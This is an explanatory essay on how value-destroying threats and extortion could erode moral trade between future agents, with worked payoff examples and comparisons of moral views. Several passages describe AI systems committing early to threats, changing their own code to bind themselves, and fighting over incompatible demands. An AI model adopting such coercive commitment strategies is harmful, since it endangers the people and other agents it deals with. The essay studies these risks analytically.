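# How value-destroying threats could undermine moral trade between future agents

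## Moral trade and the hope placed in it

Moral trade is a bargain between people who disagree about ethics, which each accepts because it makes the world better, or at least no worse, by their own moral view. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that such trade, on a cosmic scale, is the likeliest way for humanity to reach a very good future. They also warn that threats, in which one group commits to making the world worse by another group's values unless that group makes a concession, could destroy most of the gains from trade, or leave a future worse than extinction.

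### A narrow target

The argument starts from the claim that very few of the futures open to humanity come anywhere near the best of them. *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay from Forethought by the same two authors, defends this claim and uses gambles to measure value. Extinction counts as 0, and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future scores 0.5 on a given moral view if, on that view, having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin-flip between the best feasible future and extinction. A mostly-great future is one that scores at least 0.5.

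Put that way, the claim is far from obvious. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with war gone and nature restored. If this future scores below 0.5, a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting it for certain, yet taking that gamble sounds reckless.

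They reply that a single flaw can be enough to lose most of the future's value. A rich and contented society might own digital minds and treat them badly, or fill its territory with blissful beings when autonomy and understanding were what mattered, without its inhabitants ever noticing. A toy model illustrates this by treating the value of the future as the product of N independent factors, each drawn at random from between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected product is 2<sup>−N</sup>. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, and even a future at the 99.9th percentile scores only about 0.48. If 0.48 represents the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures in the model reach half of that value. The result depends heavily on multiplying the factors, though. If the model averages the five factors instead, a typical future is mostly great.

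The target is narrowest on a linear view, on which twice the resources, well used, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their total wellbeing, is the standard example. Civilisation could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the others empty would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Filling every galaxy would not be enough either, because the best uses of matter and energy probably yield far more value per unit than almost any others. Most resources would have to go to something very close to the single best use. On a bounded view, where total value cannot pass some limit, a civilisation can sometimes make up for inefficiency with size. According to Forethought's essay, most bounded views are still demanding, in many cases because a tiny proportion of bad things is enough to spoil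 the total.

### Why the authors doubt that people will converge

A narrow target would matter less if nearly everyone with power were aiming at it. They would need to arrive at what the essay calls the correct view, meaning whichever moral view is right, and act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. (A reader who doubts that any view is objectively right can substitute the one they would endorse after ideal reflection.)

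People today widely agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. A life engineered for the most pleasure could look nothing like one engineered to satisfy the most preferences, although medicine now serves both aims equally well. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it.

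Better advice and greater wealth might help. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but it would not give people a common starting point or make them want to follow where reflection led. The hope for wealth is that people who have everything they want for themselves will spend the rest on others. The essay counters this with the record of today's billionaires, who hold around $16 trillion. At a 5% real return, that yields $800 billion a year, of which they give away roughly $50 billion, or 6%. The comparison is weak, as the essay acknowledges, and billionaires reinvest much of their income, so gifts make up a larger share of what they spend.

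The main argument is a dilemma about the nature of ethics. If there are objective moral facts, the correct view would probably seem alien to most people, and they might learn it without caring, or avoid learning it for fear that they would come to care. If there are none, little would lead people with different intuitions and different ideas of how to reflect to the same view. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. This second half of the dilemma depends on mostly-great futures being a narrow target. If such futures were plentiful, two utilitarians who agreed only roughly would lose little from their differences.

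### What a minority could buy

The fallback requires much less agreement, because only a minority has to reach the correct view and want to spend most of its resources acting on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the minimum at about one person in a million, weighted by power, which by headcount would be about 8,000 people today. Such a group could not outvote the majority, but it might get much of what it wants through trade.

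The idea of moral trade comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, thinks that animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat and that Victoria will raise her donations to poverty charities from about $100 a year to 1% of her income. Without either changing their moral views, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to the poor for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price.

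Ord defines moral trade broadly, as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. This includes mixed cases, in which one party acts for moral reasons and the other for personal gain, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat and the stranger does it for the money. Mixed cases matter for the long-term future because many of the people a moral minority would have to trade with may be acting in their own interest.

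In bargaining theory, each option open to two parties gets a pair of numbers, (c₁, c₂), for how choiceworthy it is on the first party's view and on the second's. One option is the default, which is what will happen if they do not trade. Parties who trade freely will accept only options that both consider at least as good as the default, and a neutral onlooker would hope for one where no alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. When no option beats the default for both, the parties can often create one by tossing a coin between two projects or adding a side payment.

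Moral trade is not guaranteed to improve the world. Ord points out that a bargain may be bad by the standards of people outside it, or by the correct moral view if neither party holds it, though he thinks both are unlikely to happen often enough to outweigh the gains. He also notes that trade could create a perverse incentive. Someone who gives no moral weight to animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord replies that if offers of payment were making things worse overall, people would stop making them. This is less reassuring when buyers act separately, because each may have good reason to pay in a particular case even though the practice of paying attracts more people who want to be paid.

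### Dividing the galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to the whole reachable universe. In their example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, on which a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value. A smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority builds its utopia in the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy.

Suppose, for illustration, that the utilitarians have a claim to 0.1% of every galaxy and see almost no value in what the majority would do with the rest. Without trade, the future achieves about 0.1% of the value the utilitarians think possible. If they trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's share of every other galaxy, they lose only one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority gives up nothing it wanted much. The future is then mostly great, whichever group is right.

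The majority asks for so little in exchange for distant galaxies because it hardly cares about them. If its members even mildly wanted more and more galaxies, they would ask for something substantial, and the utilitarians would have little to offer.

### What makes trade rich or poor

Trade can benefit parties that value different things, and according to the essay, several such differences will probably survive however advanced technology becomes. Some groups may want star systems with rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space untouched. Some may care especially about the solar system, while others may not care about location at all. Impatient groups can trade later resources for earlier ones with groups that do not mind waiting. Groups can also differ in their attitudes to risk, and some risks will remain. For example, it may be impossible to find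 out in advance whether aliens have already settled a remote galaxy.

Two groups can also gain by using the same resources for both their purposes. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Each group might then get far more of what it values than if they split the resources in half and used them separately. The essay calls this a hybrid good.

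Two parties with rival linear views gain little from trade. Each wants as much as possible of everything for one very specific use, so neither has anything it can give up with little loss. They could still profit from a hybrid good that serves both uses, but two very specific designs are unlikely to fit together. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two groups that both prize worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

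Only one party in the galaxy example had a linear view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that such views will be more widespread in the future, which would make trade harder. Long reflection may bring more people to linear moral views. Great wealth could also make selfish people's preferences linear, once they have satisfied their ordinary wants and turn to whatever they can never have enough of. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, gives the example of people who collect galaxies like stamps.

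The share of resources that the correct view starts with then matters a lot. The essay's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will be about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences. If N is 1,000, that is one in a hundred. If resources are proportional to numbers and trade adds little, a correct view that is linear would get about 1% of the best feasible value, and less if the altruists disagree with each other. The hope placed in trade therefore depends heavily on which moral view is correct and on what everyone else comes to want.

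What moral trade can achieve also depends on when people bargain. The trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind would mostly take place before anyone settles space, and people would exchange claims to resources that nobody has yet reached. People who are not yet very rich may settle for goods that take only a small share of the resources in space, and may be much harder to satisfy later. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that some bargains are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, just as nobody can sensibly insure a house against lightning after it has been struck. But a common view is that big decisions should wait until people understand more, and a minority that will discover the correct view only after long reflection cannot bargain for it beforehand.

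### Binding contracts

Mistrust prevents much moral trade today. Victoria has to believe that Paul has really given up meat, which Ord calls factual trust. She also has to believe that he would not have given it up anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible. In *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) sketches how two countries might make one. They would build an AI whose goal is to enforce their treaty, and design all their military and police systems to comply with it. They would store copies of the AI in several places and occasionally bring back the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. Each country would have to be able to verify the other's systems, which MacAskill thinks is possible in principle if researchers learn to read the inner workings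 of such an AI. The costs of finding and negotiating a bargain should also become tiny relative to the gains, since every group could have enormous numbers of AI delegates search for deals.

Contracts of this sort would solve the problem of factual trust but not that of counterfactual trust, which Ord thinks contract law cannot address. A group with no interest in the distant galaxies could announce plans for them just to be paid to drop those plans. The ability to make binding promises also lets a group commit itself to carrying out threats.

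### The standing of the threat argument

MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about partial convergence and trade helped raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. In Forethought's summary, he calls it a big caveat that his optimism sets aside s-risks.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni wrote *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on these risks. The guide separates s-risks that arise as a side effect of large projects, those that intelligent beings cause on purpose, and those that involve no agent. A threat carried out with the resources of many galaxies would be a clear case of deliberate harm. The *Better Futures* series mostly leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse wrote in the *Better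 Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill had done this to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures very unlikely or safe to ignore.

*Convergence and Compromise* discusses threats in one short section. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance", and they describe public writing on it as very limited. They refer readers to only two works, Jesse Clifton's preface to CLR's research agenda and a 2018 article by Tobias Baumann. They say little is published partly because learning about threats can sometimes make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to share what they find. The shortage of published work is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is, and it leaves readers few sources for checking a conclusion as strong as "worse than extinction".

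## How a threat differs from a trade, and why some are carried out

The essay from Forethought explains the danger with an example. Bob cares a great deal about how people treat animals, and Alice does not care at all. Alice commits to mistreating a large number of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used to do good, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, the world is worse in his moral view than if he and Alice had never met.

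Someone who turns down a trade ends up where they would have been anyway. Alice's proposal is a threat because it takes that option away. Extortion means gaining resources or concessions by making a threat, and an executed threat is one the threatener carries out because the other party refused.

### Worse than what?

The comparison with never having met should leave Alice and her other aims in place and remove only her chance to influence Bob. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that Bob will probably prefer a world in which Alice had never been in the picture, but that is also true of some ordinary trades. Suppose Alice already runs a farm that treats animals badly because this saves her money, and Bob pays her to change her methods. He may well wish that she had never existed, yet the deal is a moral trade like Victoria's. If she instead built the farm because she expected him to pay her to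 close it, she is extorting him, even though the farm looks the same from outside.

Tobias Baumann suggests a similar test in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. He defines extortion as threatening to leave someone worse off than under a "default option" unless they hand something over. One possible default is what the threatener would have done if she were simply pursuing her own goals. Baumann admits the notion is vague.

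Philosophers call this point of comparison a baseline, and much of their debate about it goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls Nozick's essay the most important modern contribution to the topic. Threats and offers are hard to tell apart because they have the same form. Both a robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could say "your money or your life".

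The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. The robber's victim likes the outcome in which she keeps her money and gets hurt less, and people normally keep their money without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. Someone who declines to buy a holiday gets no holiday, which is normal, so the travel agent is making an offer. By this test, Alice could not turn her threat into an offer by promising Bob a reward for paying, because refusing would still leave him below the baseline.

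Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In his best-known case, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of his cases, in which a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also do something disagreeable. The addict prefers the usual sale, so in this case the baseline is what usually happens.

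Neither baseline is easy to apply to a bargain over the far future. Alan Wertheimer, a leading defender of the moral baseline, held that a proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than they ought to be. But Alice and Bob disagree about what ought to happen, and if animals have no moral claims, Alice may wrong nobody by mistreating them. The baseline of what usually happens is no easier to apply, because there is no precedent for dividing up the galaxies. If threats became common, they would also become part of what usually happens, as the beatings did for the slave. Asking what Alice would have done if she had no chance of influencing Bob avoids these problems, but the answer depends on her motives, which Bob may be unable to check.

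The test does settle some harder cases. If Alice says she will destroy a landscape that Bob treasures, and has no other reason to destroy it, she is threatening him. If she wants to build on it, paying her not to is an ordinary trade. Or suppose Alice could easily improve the lives of some beings that Bob cares about. Asking Bob for payment is an offer if she would not otherwise have helped them, even though the work is easy, but it is a threat if she would have helped them anyway and stops only to make him pay.

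Driving a hard bargain also differs from making a threat. Alice might insist on nine-tenths of the gains from a deal, but if Bob can walk away no worse off than before, she has not threatened him. She may still be exploiting him, in the usual sense of using a stronger bargaining position to keep most of the gains. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were, but he is only making them a poorer offer. The verdict changes if the stronger party has made the other's position worse beforehand. In an example from the philosopher David Zimmerman, an employer makes sure that nobody on an island can build a boat, then offers someone stranded there a job for a pittance. Taking the job leaves that person worse off than if the employer had not interfered.

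Moorhouse and MacAskill are less concerned about threats to destroy or withhold something good than about threats of harm. They argue that, for the same sacrifice, Alice can generally put more pressure on Bob by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to remove an equivalent amount of good. She can also only destroy what exists or would have existed. However, they note that the law today offers far less protection against threats to withhold a large benefit.

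### A worked example

Suppose Alice demands 30 units of resources from Bob and threatens him in case he refuses. Carrying out the threat would use up 5 units of her own resources, and Bob would consider it as bad as losing 50.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob pays | +30 | −30 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −5 | −50 |

If Bob refuses, Alice would lose 5 units by carrying out her threat and gain nothing. If Bob knows this, he can ignore her. To make the threat believable, Alice needs a commitment, meaning a binding arrangement that will make her carry it out even if she would then prefer not to.

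Once she has one, the situation looks much like an ordinary negotiation. If Bob pays 30, Alice is 35 better off and Bob is 20 better off than if she carried out the threat. This is why Baumann writes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The two parties are dividing the benefit of avoiding an outcome that both dislike. The difference is that Alice created the danger of that outcome, and Bob is 30 worse off than if she had made no threat.

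Suppose Alice thinks Bob will refuse with probability p. The threat is worth making if 30(1 − p) exceeds 5p, which means p must be below 6/7, or about 86%. If Bob refuses 80% of the time, Alice still gains 2 units on average, while Bob loses 46. A threat can therefore be worth making even when the target will probably refuse, and most such threats would end in harm.

The calculation leaves out possible drawbacks of making threats. Alice may get a bad reputation and lose later chances to trade, and Bob may retaliate. If he were certain to respond to an executed threat by leaving her another 25 units worse off, the threat would be worth making only if he refused less than half the time. But carrying out a threat might also make other people fear her. Baumann expects reputation effects to count against the threatener in most cases, but considers this far from clear.

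In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, he proposes three conditions for extortion to work well, each of which is a ratio:

- What the threatener stands to gain, divided by what carrying out the threat would cost her, should be greater than 1. In the example it is 30/5, or 6.
- What the target loses by paying, divided by the further loss he would suffer if he refused and she acted, should be less than 1. In the example it is 30/(50 − 30), or 1.5.
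- The harm to the target, divided by the cost to the threatener, should be greater than 1. In the example it is 50/5, or 10.

The example fails the second condition because Alice demands a lot compared with the harm she threatens. If Bob is sure that she will act, he still does better by giving in. If he has doubts, giving in is worthwhile only when he thinks the chance that she will act is above 30/50, or 60%. Under the second condition, the demand should in effect be less than half the harm, so that the target would give in even if he thought there was a 50% chance that the threatener was bluffing. Baumann offers the conditions as rules of thumb. A threat that fails one can still be made, and Bob's doubts make this one more likely to end in harm.

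### Why capable agents might carry out threats

It is puzzling when a threat between two capable agents is carried out, because both would have preferred a deal. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers this puzzle for highly capable AI systems, building on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states fight wars.

Some threats may be carried out because each side knows things about itself that the other does not. Suppose Bob knows that Alice will carry out her threat if he refuses her demand, but Alice does not know how much he minds the harm. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he would count it as a loss of 50, and a 20% chance that he would count it as a loss of only 20. He would accept a demand for 19 units in either case. If she demands 30, there is a 20% chance that he will refuse and she will lose 5 by carrying out the threat. Her average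 gain is then 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5, or 23, which is more than the 19 she could get with certainty.

If Bob minds the harm less than Alice thinks, both would gain if he could prove it. But saying so would not persuade her, because he would say the same if he minded it a lot. Proving it might require him to reveal other things that she could use against him. Clifton suggests that AI systems could get around this by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. This may not always be possible, because how far a large civilisation would go in a conflict could depend on so many details that nobody could find out without a computationally demanding simulation.

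Agents may also fight because they cannot commit to peace. A country might attack a rising rival because the rival cannot credibly promise not to abuse its power later. Binding contracts would help here, as they do in trade, but two parties could still make incompatible commitments before either knows what the other has done.

A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both lock in their demands before discovering that the total is 120%. If the alternative to agreement is a fight, they fight, even though neither wanted to. Each system could try to prevent this by adding that it will back down if the other has made an incompatible demand. But a system known to back down invites the other to demand more, so each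 may prefer to make its commitment unconditional.

Bob and Alice could get into the same trouble if, before either learns of the other's commitment, Alice commits to punishing a refusal and Bob commits to never giving in.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents would feel pressure to make such commitments early if they choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. These agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will usually give in to a credible threat themselves. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage, as in the game of Chicken, where a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Committing first here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, even if that happens later by the clock.

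Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit themselves, but each has a reason to commit before it has thought things through. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one. He answers the objection that people today rarely carry out ruinous threats by arguing that an AI could bind itself simply by changing its own code, and might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that brutal threats and damaging fights do happen among humans, especially where no authority governs them.

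The technology that makes trade safer therefore has mixed effects on threats. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict notes that credibility matters for contracts and peace settlements, but also for commitments to carry out or refuse threats. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats and so increase total losses from conflict.

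### Could everyone just refuse?

The main objection to this argument is that a rational agent would refuse every threat. If Alice knows that Bob will never give in, she can only lose 5 units by threatening him, so she leaves him alone and he never suffers for his policy.

Refusing looks like a mistake once a credible threat has arrived. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects from that point on, and if Alice is sure to carry out her threat, giving up 30 is better than losing 50. Other theories account for the fact that Alice may have predicted Bob's choice before deciding whether to threaten him. In evidential and timeless decision theory, he can consider, in different ways, the link between his refusal and her earlier decision. In updateless decision theory, he follows the policy that would have looked best before he learned that anyone had threatened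 him.

Refusing to give in to threats can be worthwhile even if it does not deter all of them. Suppose Alice would certainly threaten Bob if he were someone who gives in, and he would then lose 30. If he always refuses, and the probability that she still threatens him and carries out the threat is q, his expected loss is 50q. Refusing is the better policy if q is below 60%.

Even without an unusual decision theory, an agent has a reason to refuse, because giving in to one threatener encourages others. Baumann mentions the US policy of not paying ransoms to terrorists, and notes that announcing a policy publicly can make it more credible, because giving in would then damage one's reputation.

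The same kind of reasoning might discourage agents from making threats. Suppose Alice and Bob do not yet know which of them will be able to threaten the other. A successful threat moves 30 units from one to the other, so on average they gain nothing, while an executed threat leaves them 55 units worse off in total. An updateless agent might therefore decide never to use extortion, even after learning that it is the one able to make the threat, if it thought other agents' decisions were linked closely enough to its own.

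These arguments give capable agents good reasons to resist threats, but some agents may still make them. Bob's policy of refusing can deter Alice only if she knows about it and believes it before she commits herself. Everyone has a reason to claim that they never give in, including people who would. In the worked example, if Alice could not tell the refusers from the rest, more than six in seven of her potential targets would have to refuse before threats stopped being worthwhile for her. Until then, the refusers would suffer most of the harm.

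Alice may also commit first. If Bob can ignore evidence that her threat is real, she can adopt a policy of ignoring evidence that he will refuse. Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents that can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. Bob might refuse and Alice might give up, but it seems just as plausible that Alice commits to acting and Bob gives in. Baumann finds no obvious solution. Being better at prediction might even be a disadvantage, because an agent that can see the other's commitments is more easily influenced by them. CLR's agenda treats a decision to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment, so adopting it could be another move in the race to commit first.

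In repeated dealings, Alice may have a further reason to punish refusal, since carrying out one threat can make the next more believable. And some agents will not follow the reasoning. An agent that uses causal decision theory may pay whenever a threat is credible enough, which keeps threats profitable. A spiteful agent may need no commitment to carry out a threat, because it gets some satisfaction from the harm itself. Clifton thinks extreme spite is unlikely, however. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some decision theories may be more vulnerable to threats than others, but leave the question out of their essay.

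A policy of refusing threats must also define a threat, which raises the problem of the baseline again. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that both decide to resist and heavily punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could have gained. These solutions can divide the gains differently. When the systems meet years later, each sees what the other considers a fair demand as bullying, and their commitments to punish bullying lead them into war.

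## How much value threats could destroy

### Two kinds of loss

Threats can reduce value on the correct moral view in two ways. Threateners do harm when their targets refuse, and they gain resources when their targets give in. Executed threats are unusually damaging because threateners design them to be bad. On any given moral view, most ways of using matter and energy are far from both the best and the worst. A group that ignores Bob's values will probably fill its galaxies with things he considers more or less worthless, but if Alice wants to pressure him, she will look for whatever he minds most. This is why Forethought warns in its summary that executed threats could bring about outcomes that many groups specifically do not want.

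The losses from giving in to a threat are more limited. If Bob has a linear view and hands over half his resources, he loses half the value he could have produced. If he hands over everything, he loses all of that value, but the result is no worse than extinction unless Alice uses the resources for things he considers bad. If his view is bounded and a single galaxy would bring him close to the limit, he could give up all his other galaxies and lose very little.

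Moorhouse and MacAskill add in their Forethought essay that people with the correct view may be less likely to threaten others, and conclude that these people could lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. They do not explain why these people would make fewer threats, but there are at least two possible reasons. First, the correct view may forbid extortion, or make its holders unwilling to risk having to do serious harm. Second, its holders may care about more things than their opponents do. For example, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals because their suffering does not matter to her. If Bob cares about both animals and people, almost anything he could do to frighten her would harm someone he cares about.

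Neither reason is conclusive. A view that judges acts only by their results might permit threats that raise resources for a good purpose. People who never make threats can refuse to give in to them, though they then risk the threat being carried out.

### The arithmetic of executed threats

The essay's only numbers on the size of the loss are in a footnote. In its example, executed threats use 1% of all resources in the worst possible way. If bads count as much as goods, the value of the future falls from 100% of the best feasible value to 98%. One point is lost because those resources no longer produce anything good, and the other because they produce something equally bad. If bads count 100 times as much as goods, the same resources do 100 points of harm, against 99 points of good from everything else, which makes the future slightly worse than extinction.

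As an illustration, the same sum can be written for any share of resources t and any weight w on bads:

value = (1 − t) − wt

The value reaches zero when t = 1/(1 + w). It drops below one half once t passes half that share, and the future is then no longer mostly great.

This formula assumes that all the other resources serve the correct view perfectly, which is very optimistic given how narrow the target is. If the future without threats would achieve only a fraction F of the best feasible value, the formula becomes F(1 − t) − wt, which reaches zero when t = F/(F + w). The table gives this value of t, the share of resources that executed threats would have to use up, for each case.

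| Weight on bads | No longer mostly great (F = 1) | As bad as extinction (F = 1) | As bad as extinction (F = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1% |

The last column matters most if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that futures tend to fall far short of the best. If a future achieves only a tenth of the possible value, far fewer executed threats are enough to cancel out that value.

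### Why bads might outweigh goods

The essay gives three reasons why bads might count for more. Negative-leaning ethical views give suffering more weight than a comparable amount of happiness. On other views, the value of good things has a limit but the disvalue of bad things does not, so in a large enough future the goods can no longer compensate for the bads. Finally, a given quantity of resources might create much more suffering than happiness, in which case even someone who weighs the two equally would have to use a high w.

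Threateners have a reason to look for ways to do a lot of harm with few resources. In the earlier worked example, Alice lost 5 units by carrying out the threat, which was as bad for Bob as losing 50. But such methods also let a threatener make a frightening threat with fewer resources, so a high w may come with a low t. The damage depends on w times t, and the essay's footnote varies w while holding t at 1%.

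In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill writes that his draft work on moral uncertainty suggests giving bads like suffering some more weight than goods like happiness, but not vastly more. He personally estimates 4 to 10 times as much. With that range and F = 1, executed threats using 1% of resources would reduce the future's value by 5 to 11 percentage points, and they would have to use 9% to 20% of resources to make the future as bad as extinction. The weight of 100 that makes the footnote's future negative is at least ten times his estimate.

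He also expects people to create bads less often than they pass up chances to create goods. That seems reasonable when harm is a side effect or a mistake, since few people want it for its own sake. The assumption is less safe when people can profit by committing to do harm.

### Adding up goods and bads

On a bounded view, much depends on whether the limit applies before or after goods and bads are combined. Let g be the quantity of goods in a future and b the quantity of bads, measured so that equal quantities cancel out. Let v be a function that levels off as the quantity of good grows. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads first and then applies v, so the value is v(g − b). Separate aggregation applies v to each total and adds the results, so the value is v(g) + v(−b).

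Suppose value has an upper limit of +1 and a lower limit of −1. A civilisation fills the 10<sup>22</sup> stars it can reach, using 99% for good things and 1% for executed threats. Under joint aggregation, the equivalent of 98% of the stars is left as net good. This is vastly more than it takes to approach the upper limit, so the future scores almost +1. Under separate aggregation, the goods also score almost +1, but 1% of the stars is 10<sup>20</sup> stars, which is enough to bring the bads close to −1. The total is about zero, the same as for extinction.

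Far smaller amounts of harm can spoil the future on this kind of view. Forethought's companion essay supposes that a common-sense utopia around a single star gets at least halfway to the upper limit. If the view treats goods and bads symmetrically, one star system full of bads also gets at least halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that used one star in 10<sup>22</sup> for bad things could therefore score no more than about 0.5, however well it used the rest.

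Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation more natural than joint aggregation, partly because joint aggregation has what they call a scale-tipping problem. On a joint view, a future with a million galaxies of bads, exactly balanced by galaxies of goods, is equal in value to extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star makes that future mostly great. They find it strange that such a tiny change could make so much difference.

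They also doubt that value could have a meaningful lower limit. If a world was already close to the limit, a separate view could recommend adding any amount of suffering for the sake of a little more happiness. They argue that making a dystopia bigger could always make it twice as bad, so its disvalue should keep growing. Without a lower limit, however, bounded views tend to favour extinction. In one of the essay's examples, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, so a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of the worst future cancels out the value of an otherwise certain best future.

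Separate aggregation also faces an objection from a reader called OscarD, who commented on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025). He objects that it is hard to say whether the view should add up moments, whole lives or galaxies. He suggests multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off when welfare is positive but not when it is negative. MacAskill replies that this is close to a view first proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. He agrees that it avoids scale-tipping, but thinks it would probably still make near-term extinction look very attractive. Under OscarD's proposal, a few executed threats would slightly lower the average, so the loss would be small as long as the average stayed well above zero.

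### Verdicts by moral view

Forethought's essay combines these distinctions to reach a set of verdicts, assuming that executed threats take up "a small but meaningful fraction" of future resources. The last column instead gives its verdicts if people prevent such threats.

| Upper limit on value? | How goods and bads combine | Do bads weigh heavily? | Mostly-great future, with some executed threats | Mostly-great future, without them |
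|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly | No | Likely | Within reach |
| Yes | Jointly | Yes | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Yes | Separately, with a lower limit at least as large as the upper one | Either | Unlikely: the total is zero at most | Within reach |
| Yes | Separately, with no lower limit or a far larger one | Yes | Unlikely: the total is probably negative | Within reach |
| No | Either | No | Uncertain: plausible if the view combines well with others, otherwise unlikely | Unlikely for linear views |
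| No | Either | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely for linear views |

Without threats, only people with linear views would miss out on a mostly-great future, because those with rival linear views have little to offer each other in trade. Preventing threats would still help them, since they would keep resources they might otherwise lose to extortion and avoid the harm from executed threats.

The optimistic verdict for separate aggregation is hard to reconcile with the companion essay. If bads on one star in 10<sup>22</sup> are enough to spoil the future, it doesn't matter whether they come from a threat, cruelty or neglect. Stopping threats would secure a mostly-great future only if trade also removed almost every other source of harm. People with this kind of view might have enough resources to arrange that, because they need few for the good things they want and could offer the rest to others in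 exchange for avoiding bad ones. But they would have to reach agreement with practically everyone.

### How many threats would people carry out?

The verdicts depend on what share of resources executed threats would use. The essay assumes 1% but gives no reason to expect that rather than a tenth or a millionth of it. On a symmetric view with joint aggregation, the share hardly matters unless it is large, but on a view with separate aggregation, even a millionth of 1% would be far too much.

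The incentives behind extortion suggest a rough limit on the resources used to carry out threats. Threateners who care only about gaining resources won't make threats if they expect carrying them out to use more than they gain from targets who give in. If they all calculate correctly, executed threats will on average use less than extortion brings in. A group with 1% of all resources can't hand over more than 1%, so executed threats against it should also use less than 1%. Threateners who are spiteful or misjudge their targets could exceed this limit. Even threats within the limit could destroy a lot of value if bads count 100 times as much as goods.

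The footnote's figures are for worst-case threats, and many executed threats would be less harmful. Alice only needs to threaten something bad enough to make Bob give in, which may be much less bad than the worst thing she could do. Some threats would also be aimed at people with mistaken views. If Alice threatens to build shrines to a god that Bob considers false, and the correct view is indifferent to worship, carrying out the threat wastes resources but creates nothing bad. Threats of suffering are different, because suffering is bad on most moral views, and probably on the correct one, whoever is threatened.

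### The 5–10% estimate and futures worse than nothing

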